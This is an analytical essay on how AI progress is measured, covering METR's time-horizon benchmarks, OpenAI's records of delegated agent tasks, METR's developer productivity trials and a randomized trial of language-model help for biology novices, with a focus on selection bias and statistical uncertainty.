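If METR's time estimates for the new tasks were all off by the same factor, the error would cancel in comparisons between models measured only on those tasks, but not in comparisons with older models measured on the old tasks. Suppose the best horizon really doubled three times in a year, once every four months, and METR's estimates for the new tasks were all twice as long as they should be. A chart combining the old and new measurements would show four doublings, one every three months, and progress would seem to have sped up just when the suite changed. METR could check for this by timing people on a random sample of the new tasks, which would be far cheaper than timing them on every task.

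## Automatically scored tasks and real research work

METR's suite is limited in the kind of task it contains as well as in task length. METR needs about a thousand runs to measure one model, and paying an expert to judge every run would be slow and expensive, so a program grades them. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success, so that a person or a model can start without knowing a project's history. Lee notes in the newsletter Understanding AI that most AI benchmarks consist of tasks like these.

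These requirements exclude much of what people do at work. Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgments. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, they seldom require the model to conserve a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Little changes in a task's environment unless the model changes it. For example, such a suite could not include a decision about which of three research projects to drop, because no program could check whether the decision was right.

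Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks that a program can score, such as coding and mathematics problems. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Newsroom America reports that this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A test suite of automatically scored tasks therefore probably overrepresents what models do best.

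Forecasters often reason from success on gradable tasks to success on ordinary work. Let g be the share of a job's tasks that a program can grade, p the model's success rate on those, and u its success rate on the rest. Then

success rate on the whole job = g × p + (1 − g) × u

This is the same formula as for survey nonresponse, with ungradable tasks in place of people who didn't answer. If a program can grade 30% of the job and the model passes 80% of that part, its success rate on the whole job could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. Training gives a reason to assume the model does no better on ungradable tasks than on gradable ones, which lowers the upper limit to 80%. To narrow the range further, someone has to measure u, the model's success rate on the ungradable tasks.

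### When people judge the work

METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work on the same tasks holistically instead of with an algorithm. Tests check a program's output only in the cases their writer thought of, and they don't check whether the code is readable enough for a colleague to maintain.

Stricter grading can shorten a time horizon considerably. Suppose reviewers reject one in five of the solutions that pass the tests, whatever the length of the task. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, a ten-hour 50% horizon falls to about five and a half hours. If reviewers reject half of the passing solutions, the model doesn't reach 50% on tasks of any length. But if the rejection rate stays constant as models improve, the horizon still doubles as fast as it does when only the tests are used.

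METR also rated its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, meant to capture what makes real work harder than its tasks, and compared the messier and tidier halves. According to Witkin, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks METR should have made this its main result. This result is good evidence that a model's overall score overstates what it can do on untidy work. But the figure dates from March 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour, and the messier tasks may also have been longer. Even the messier half is graded automatically, so the least tidy work is still missing from METR's tasks.

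METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar pattern inside AI companies. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to verify, such as searching for security flaws. They were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment.

In one of the judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used for METR's November 2026 update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR (2026) may have used the same task in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models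 fell short on open-ended tasks.

How much the failed designs show depends on how many there were. If there were ten, a model whose designs were useful 26% of the time would still have had a 5% chance of producing no useful ones. With fifty, the same would be true of a model with a 6% success rate. The result also depends on how often METR's researchers would approve a human colleague's design. They could compare the two approval rates by mixing human designs with the models' and removing the names. The task with philosophical arguments has a human comparison, but it measures agreement with earlier raters, who may be wrong about the philosophy.

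Open-ended work can be difficult for models even when a program can grade it. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, scored by training time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%, so $10,000 of human work would buy roughly 4%. After 78 earlier records, most easy improvements were gone, and contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The difficulty of finding new ideas is therefore part of the gap between benchmarks and research, separate from the difficulty of grading the work.

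### OpenAI's records of delegated work

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks its researchers give to coding agents. Nobody designed these tasks as a test, and many would never have been included in a benchmark.

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, an AI agent classified whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted tasks by estimates of how long a person would have taken and counted only those whose outcome the classifier could establish. In the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

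*The jagged frontier*, a November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, reports how often agents succeeded on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI had updated its method, so an analyst should not combine the November figures with the September ones.

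The rates differ widely by kind of work. The table below covers August to October and includes figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The table's rows mix broad categories, such as analysis, with particular tasks.

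| Kind of work | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The order does not match how easily a program could grade the work. Code for serving models is fairly easy to test but comes last, while communication is hard to grade and comes near the top. Task length may explain some of this, since answering a question usually takes less time than writing a piece of software. Researchers may also accept a decent summary more readily than code that almost works.

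These records have their own selection problem because researchers choose what to delegate. Someone who has watched an agent fail at a kind of task will probably stop assigning it, so the failures that would have followed never enter the data. High-level planning also made up a minimal share of the agents' output, according to OpenAI's September report, so the success rates provide little information about how well agents choose what to work on. According to the iXBT article, researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, though some who worked on pretraining had developed ideas together with an agent.

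Counting only tasks with a clear outcome brings back a milder form of the selection found in benchmarks. If the classifier could determine the outcome of 60% of tasks and agents succeeded at 46% of those, the success rate for all delegated tasks could be anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on how the other 40% turned out.

OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate could account for part of the rise since March. Its September report found that the use of agents had grown especially for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. If monitoring grew from 10% to 25% of tasks and replaced code for serving models, the overall success rate would rise by 8 points even if the agents had not improved. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 23 points. A change in delegation could explain nearly all of that rise only if researchers had gone from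 delegating almost nothing but code for serving models to delegating 39% monitoring, which is hard to believe.

The mix of tasks may also have changed in the other direction. OpenAI says that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. If those are harder than the earlier tasks in the same time band, the figures understate the improvement. The company could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the mix by giving October's agents a random sample of the tasks from March.

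### Naam's case against the forecasts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that such records contradict influential forecasts of AI progress. He estimates from the companies' data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI.

For the benchmark side, Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Among the models METR has measured, an increase of about five points has accompanied a doubling of the 80% horizon. By this rule, the horizons would be roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as their respective figures. He finds an even larger gap, more than a hundredfold, for the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast in which AI soon takes over AI research. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far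 more slowly from June to October than either forecast implies.

A gap this large is a serious problem for anyone who reads a benchmark horizon as the length of real work an agent can do alone, but it does not by itself imply slower progress. If horizons on real work stayed 33 times shorter and both horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months.

METR times people who are new to a task, which may explain part of the gap. Naam writes that earlier estimates showed experts in the field working up to ten times faster, and that his gaps are even larger. If the difference is tenfold, and OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the project, a 33-fold gap shrinks to 3.3-fold, or about seven months of progress at METR's rate.

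The rest is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length, such as when a real task fails because the request was ambiguous or a tool broke. For example, an agent might have an 80% horizon of eight hours on clean tasks, with a slope of 0.6, but also fail a fixed share of tasks of every length for such reasons.

| Tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|
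| None | 8 hours |
| 5% | 5.7 hours |
| 10% | 3.6 hours |
| 15% | 1.6 hours |
| 18% | 34 minutes |

At 20% the horizon is zero, however capable the agent is. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this problem and says the uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much. But near the bottom of the table, a difference of three percentage points changes the horizon almost threefold, so the result depends on an adjustment that is hard to get right.

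His claim about growth matters more, because a slower trend would delay the forecasts by far more than a constant gap would. The four success rates that OpenAI published for March and October allow a rough check. With each time band represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a curve of the kind METR uses gives the following horizons.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
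| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, agents inside OpenAI improved almost as fast as METR's trend, in which the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. At 80%, they hardly improved, which agrees with Naam. Going from 16-minute tasks to tasks that take a working month of 160 hours requires a little over nine doublings. That takes about three years at one doubling every four months and more than fourteen years at one every 19 months.

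The slow trend at 80% is the weaker of the two results, because it comes from extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the March success rate for the longer tasks had been 11% instead of 13%, March's 80% horizon would have been 22 minutes, and the table would show a decline. The same change would lengthen the doubling time at 50% from five months to seven. If the share of ambiguous or broken tasks rose from 10% to 15% as researchers delegated more work, that alone would cancel a full doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam's comparison starts in June and uses more of OpenAI's data, so it avoids some of these problems, but a rise in ambiguous or broken tasks would still affect it.

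METR's best reply is that it never claimed its horizons would hold for all work. It expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and a 33-fold gap is well within that range. When it looked at other domains, it found different horizons but similar exponential trends. That supports using its chart to estimate the pace of progress, though only for work that someone could score. METR (2026) also acknowledges that its trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, so a different mix inside a company could have a somewhat different trend. As Naam concedes, the AI 2027 scenario used METR-style task lengths, and it said that real work might lag well behind. OpenAI's records count against extending a forecast about METR-style tasks to the automation of research, but they can't refute the forecast about the tasks themselves.

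Forecasters who expect rapid automation can also point to the pace of research itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Naam replies that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

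An agent with a low success rate can still speed up work a lot if its failures are quick to spot. Suppose a researcher delegates three-hour tasks to an agent that completes 46% of them, and does the rest herself. If she needs 15 minutes to check each result, she saves an average of 68 minutes per task. If checking takes 90 minutes, as it might for work that no program can grade, she loses an average of about 7 minutes per task.

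## METR's developer productivity trials: participants who will not work without AI

A randomized trial can directly measure how much time AI saves. Researchers randomly assign some of each person's tasks to be done with AI and the rest without it, then compare the times. *Uplift* is the improvement in speed or success that access to AI causes. METR has run two such trials with software developers. The first, in early 2025, found that AI slowed them down. The second, begun later that year, gave no reliable answer because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

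### The slowdown of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. Sixteen developers listed bugs to fix and features to add in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

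Tasks differ in difficulty, so METR used the developers' forecasts to allow for that. Apart from random error, its model is

log(time taken) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. For tasks with the same forecast, e^b is the time taken with AI divided by the time taken without it. The estimate of b was about 0.17, which makes the ratio 1.19. Access to AI therefore made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but slightly harder tasks had landed in the AI condition by chance.

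Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, while economists forecast 39% and machine learning experts 38%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They were free to stop using AI at any time, so if they had judged its effect correctly, having access to it should hardly have slowed them down.

The slowdown result is now out of date. It applies to developers who knew their large, old projects very well and used models with a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. The study also found that developers can be wrong about whether AI saves them any time at all, which still matters for interpreting later studies.

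Becker and colleagues also considered whether developers who rely heavily on AI might have refused to take part. Nobody gave that reason during recruitment, but one participant later said they would be unlikely to join another such study because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

### The second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and lower pay of $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Ten had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

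| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR wrote the second result as a "speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time, and readers have misunderstood it in opposite ways. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, states that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", apparently taking -18% for another slowdown. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) reports that others presented the figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost, and points out that METR had called the data too compromised to give reliable results.

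Both intervals from the second trial are consistent with AI saving no time. The evidence of a change between the trials is somewhat stronger. For the returning developers, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell 31%, from 1.19 to 0.82. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the interval for that drop is roughly 5% to 50%. But only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and those ten were still willing to give up AI for half their tasks. METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

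### What the coin flip cannot balance

Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks alike, on average, in everything settled beforehand, but only among the tasks that developers submitted. When METR (2026) surveyed the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Other developers declined to join at all. METR thinks this was mainly because developers now expected more from AI, and that the lower pay probably contributed.

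The withheld tasks are an example of truncation, and METR does not know how many there were. Let w be the share of working time they would take up if developers did everything without AI, m the saving measured on submitted tasks, and v the saving AI would bring on the withheld ones. Then

true saving = (1 − w) × m + w × v

Suppose the tasks developers withhold from the trial make up 30% of their working time, and AI would halve the time those tasks take. If the trial measures a 4% saving on the remaining tasks, the true saving across all their work is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 18%. The measured saving is less than a quarter of the true one, even though the trial randomized its tasks correctly. Recruiting more developers who withhold tasks in the same way would make the 4% estimate more precise but no closer to 18%.

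The 30% in this example is an assumed share of working time, whereas METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any work. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their work, only 10% of working time would be missing, and the true saving would be about 9%. But the missing share can be much larger if developers withhold long tasks. A developer who submits nine two-hour tasks and withholds one 20-hour task leaves out more than half of their working time.

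Developers who refuse to join have a similar effect. If they account for a fifth of all developers' working time, and AI would save them 40% of that time, the 18% saving in the example rises to 22% across all developers.

Selection also occurred after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them. Suppose half of all tasks take two hours without AI, half take ten, and AI halves both times. The average is then six hours without AI and three with it. If developers abandon half of the long no-AI tasks, the average for finished no-AI tasks is only 4.7 hours, and AI seems to reduce completion time by 36% instead of 50%. METR's model would correct for this if developers had forecast which tasks would be long, but not if they gave up on tasks that turned out harder than expected.

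Unfinished tasks are easier to account for than withheld ones because METR has a record of them. In the first trial, developers unintentionally left seven no-AI tasks and six AI tasks unfinished. Becker and colleagues could therefore repeat the analysis with only the developers who had finished all their tasks, and they found a similar slowdown of 21%.

Even for finished tasks, the recorded time may be wrong. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Someone who spends two hours supervising agents on two tasks has spent one hour per task, but might record two hours for each.

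### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers. Without assumptions about the withheld tasks, however, the data support only an upper bound, because AI can save at most 100% of a task's time but can add any amount to it. With 30% of working time withheld and a measured saving of 4%, the true saving is at most 33% and has no lower limit.

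METR's claim therefore depends on AI being more helpful on the withheld tasks than on the submitted ones. The developers chose which tasks to withhold, and in the first trial developers were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time. But METR's claim only requires developers to know which tasks AI helps with most, even if they misjudge how much time it saves.

The first trial suggests that AI helps more on tasks where developers expect it to save more time. Becker and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by expected time saving. The slowdown shrank steadily as the expected saving rose, and it disappeared in the top group, where developers expected to save a third of their time or more. Becker and colleagues warn against relying too much on any of their subgroup results, because each subgroup contains few tasks.

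*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum post signed TFD, independently analyses the second trial's data and supports the same conclusion. It finds a time saving of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. However, TFD looked for a cutoff that produced a large difference, and gives no confidence intervals. Estimates for individual developers also varied, with the highest at 25%.

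TFD then tried to estimate the effect of selection by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest savings in the data. This gave a saving of about 20%, which TFD presents as a deliberately high illustration, not a best guess. The estimate also can't account for tasks that AI shortens from 20 hours to two if developers submitted none.

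Developers could still overestimate the savings on the tasks they withhold. In the first trial, they expected tasks to take 0.76 times as long with AI, and the tasks took 1.19 times as long, so they were too optimistic by a factor of about 1.57. If they are equally optimistic about withheld tasks, a task they expect AI to halve will really take 0.78 times as long, a saving of 22%. A task they expect to shrink from 20 hours to two will take just over three hours, which is still a saving of 84%. With 30% of working time withheld and a measured saving of 4%, the possibilities include these:

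| AI's effect on the withheld tasks | Effect on all tasks |
|---|---|
| 19% longer, as in the first trial | 3% longer |
| No change | 3% shorter |
| 4% shorter, as on submitted tasks | 4% shorter |
| 22% shorter | 9% shorter |
| 50% shorter | 18% shorter |
| 84% shorter | 28% shorter |

The measured figure is about one percentage point too high if AI saves no time on the withheld tasks, but more than 20 points too low if it saves a great deal of time on them.

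The main reason to doubt METR's lower-bound claim is that people may dislike working without AI for reasons unrelated to speed. One participant compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, which is a complaint about effort as well as time. In the first trial, some developers said that working with AI felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards, although most had been slower with AI. If developers withhold the most tedious tasks, and AI makes those tasks more pleasant but no faster, the estimate isn't a lower bound.

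Differences in quality could also make the measured saving too large or too small. Some developers told METR that the quality of their work, or the amount of testing and documentation they did, differed between the two conditions. If they did less careful work with AI, part of the 4% isn't a real saving.

METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, because developers in both trials seem to have had some idea of where AI helps most. But the 4% is uncertain. The new developers' interval runs from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown. If AI halves the time of the withheld 30%, that becomes a saving of between about 26% and 9%. This range covers only sampling error and would shift if either assumption were wrong.

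### Designs that nobody has a reason to refuse

METR has proposed six ways to continue the research. Each reduces some of the selection but has weaknesses of its own.

| Design | What it improves | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or withhold tasks | Long projects may not fit |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Nobody can withhold tasks | The task may not resemble people's normal work |
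| Each developer works either with AI or without it throughout | Withholding particular tasks matters less | More people refuse, and the estimate is less precise |
| Records of ordinary AI use | Nobody has to give up AI | The records omit tasks people do without AI |
| Questionnaires | Nobody has to give up AI | Many people do not answer, and those who do may misjudge the effect |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No participants are needed | The tests do not measure how much faster people work |

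Giving developers a fixed task stops them from choosing what to submit, but it also means they are unfamiliar with the work. In the first trial, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew well, so a trial with an unfamiliar task might exaggerate how much AI helps experts on their own projects.

Assigning each developer to a single condition would lead more developers to refuse, as METR notes, because a participant would risk losing AI for the whole trial instead of half of it. Developers assigned to the no-AI group might also drop out. METR could count the dropouts but would not know how long their work would have taken.

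METR had already tried the fourth approach on seven of its own technical staff, using 5,305 transcripts of their work with the coding tool Claude Code in January 2026 (METR, 2026). A language model estimated how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR divided that estimate by the time the person had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

These transcripts have the opposite selection problem from the trial. Developers withheld from the trial some of the tasks where they expected AI to help most, while the transcripts contain only tasks for which people chose AI. METR therefore describes the transcript figures as a soft upper bound on uplift. For example, someone who works with AI for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends another four hours in meetings gets through 20 hours of work in eight, so their overall gain is 2.5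 times.

Even the transcript estimate can overstate the benefit, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a small check of one person's work, these tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. But the person with the highest estimate ran more than two agents at once on average, which a trial built around one task at a time may not capture. The lower bound from the trial and the upper bound from the transcripts can't simply be combined into a range, because they apply to different people and tasks.

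### What developers say

A questionnaire can include people who would never agree to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, students and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR expected the increase in value to be smaller than the increase in speed, because people may use AI to quickly build things they do not much need.

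Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while a much larger share of its own staff and their contacts did. People who get a lot out of AI may have been more likely to respond. Respondents who use AI more reported larger gains, but that could also be because AI helps them more. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group it examined. They may have learned from the first trial to be more realistic, or they may have overcorrected.

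The first trial gives a rough idea of how much to discount such answers. After it ended, developers believed that AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%, so their estimates were too favourable by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80). If the survey's respondents were wrong by the same factor, a reported threefold gain in speed would really be twofold. But that factor comes from 16 people using older tools, and nobody has measured it for the survey's respondents.

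METR looked more closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of ten times or more. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Anthropic staff have reported average gains of about the same size in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

In the survey, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable a year later, and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. Like the trial results, these figures suggest that AI's benefits are growing. However, respondents gave all three estimates at once, so the 2025 figure depends on memory and on what they already believed about AI's progress. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their forecasts with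 their later reports.

### Comparing one AI with another

METR's newest trial avoids the problem of refusal by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes the pilot, in which participants worked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They each had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

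Participants couldn't withhold tasks, and they had no reason to avoid the study for fear of having to work without AI. But this is a pilot with a single task, which METR chose. A program's running time is easy to measure, and the speed-up from AI may be smaller in research where progress is harder to judge.

The comparison also can't show how much either model helps relative to no AI. Fable 5 makes people 3.6 times as fast at this task if Opus 4.6 makes them twice as fast, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 makes no difference. Repeating the trial with each new model would let METR track how quickly uplift grows, much as it tracks the doubling of time horizons, but it would still need some people to do the task without AI to learn the total uplift.

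## A trial of AI help for laboratory novices: what a null result rules out

Unlike METR's developers, beginners in a biology laboratory don't have to give up a habit of using AI there when a trial assigns them to work without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to work with language models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted five tasks that model steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

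Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, so if language models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about three times in four. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

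With so few completers, one or two people can change the ratio substantially. Five completers with language models and four without would have given a ratio of 1.23, and six and three would have given 1.97. Dropouts are a smaller problem than in METR's trials, because Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions as not completing, and they were split almost evenly between the two groups, 13 and 12.

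### What the trial could have detected

With five completers in the internet group, the language-model group would have needed at least 13, or 17%, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A true success rate of 17% would have produced a significant result only a little more than half the time, because the counts in both groups vary by chance. An 80% chance of a significant result would have required a true rate of about 21% or 22%, more than three times the internet group's 6.6%.

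The second column of the table below gives the chance, before the trial, that an effect of each size would produce a significant result. The third column compares how well that effect and no effect fit the actual result, using for each hypothesis the internet-group success rate that gives the best fit.

| True effect on the success rate | Chance of a significant result | How much more probable the actual result is if there is no effect |
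|---|---|---|
| Doubled, from 6.6% to 13% | 29% | 2.6 times |
| Tripled, to 20% | 73% | 7 times |
| Quadrupled, to 26% | 94% | 18 times |

The trial is good evidence against a fourfold uplift but weak evidence against a doubling. Someone who previously thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of about 28%. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial was slightly more sensitive, with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

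The researchers had planned for a much easier sequence of tasks. Their simulations assumed success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, and at those rates 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of a significant result. At the rates they found, they would have needed more than 500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to co-author Luca Righetti in a post for METR (2026).

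### Why a task that almost nobody finishes hides differences

The precision of a ratio between two success rates depends mainly on the number of people who succeed. If a people succeed in one group and b in the other, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is roughly

√(1/a + 1/b − 1/77 − 1/76)

With four people finishing in one group and five in the other, the standard error is 0.65 on the log scale, so the 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by about 3.6 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.6. If the same 153 participants had succeeded at the planned rates, about 31 and 14 would have finished, the standard error would have been 0.28, and the factor would have been 1.7.

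Counting only people who completed every task also ignores partial progress. A participant who finished two core tasks counts the same as one who never started. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task.

| Task | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
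| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |

If success at cloning and success at virus production had been unrelated, about two people in each group would have managed both. At least four did in one group and at least five in the other, which suggests that a few able participants account for most of the completions. The main outcome may therefore be a better measure of whether language models help the best novices than of whether they help the typical one.

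Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps, and the language-model group was ahead at 21 of 22. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few persistent people can put their group ahead at many steps. This makes the result weaker evidence than a lead in 21 of 22 independent comparisons would be. An analysis that accounts for this ordering estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that language models helped people get further.

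### The estimate made afterwards

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It gives each participant a level of skill and each task its own effect of language models, but assumes that these effects resemble one another. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that language models multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that they help at all is about 86%. (The upper limit happens to equal the one for the main result, but that one concerned finishing the whole core sequence.)

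Choosing an analysis after seeing the data makes its interval less trustworthy. A 95% interval is supposed to contain the truth 95% of the time if researchers follow the same procedure whatever they find, but Hong and colleagues might not have built their model if more people had finished. They reduce this worry by publishing their code and showing that three alternative models give similar combined estimates.

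The assumption that effects are similar across tasks matters more. Over three quarters of the successes in the trial came from the two easiest tasks, pipetting and cell culture. The statistical model uses results from these tasks to help estimate the effect on the hard tasks, which had few successes. If language models are good at explaining routine procedures but bad at problems that need careful analysis, the figure of 1.42 will be too high for the hard tasks.

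The cell culture result deserves less weight for a related reason. Its p-value was 0.059, and 0.025 among participants who attended nearly every session. The team had planned to test four tasks separately and did not adjust for the number of tests. Even if language models had no effect on any of the tasks, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.059 or lower about 22% of the time.

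### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares each group's median forecasts with the outcome. The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups.

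| | Internet only | With language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The forecasts for the language-model group were clearly too high. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 participants would have been about 1 in a million. Even at the 16% that superforecasters predicted, the chance would have been less than 1 in 250.

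The trial's results are consistent with the forecasts of relative uplift. Dividing the medians gives ratios of 2.25 for all forecasters, 2 for superforecasters and 1.3 for virologists, all within the trial's interval. In percentage points, however, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with language models to 7 points better, which excludes every difference in the table. The forecasters were therefore wrong about how many novices would succeed and how many more would do so with AI, but they may still have been right that AI doubles a novice's chances.

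### Reassurance and its critics

The strongest case for reassurance rests on the low success rate. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, all the materials, unlimited attempts and models without safety classifiers, yet only 5.2% of those with language models finished (95% interval: 2% to 13%). A real attacker would also have to obtain the equipment and materials. Models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests at the time, so anyone who had used those scores to judge what novices could do had good reason to worry less. Righetti concludes that the risk from mid-2025 models was lower than most experts had thought.

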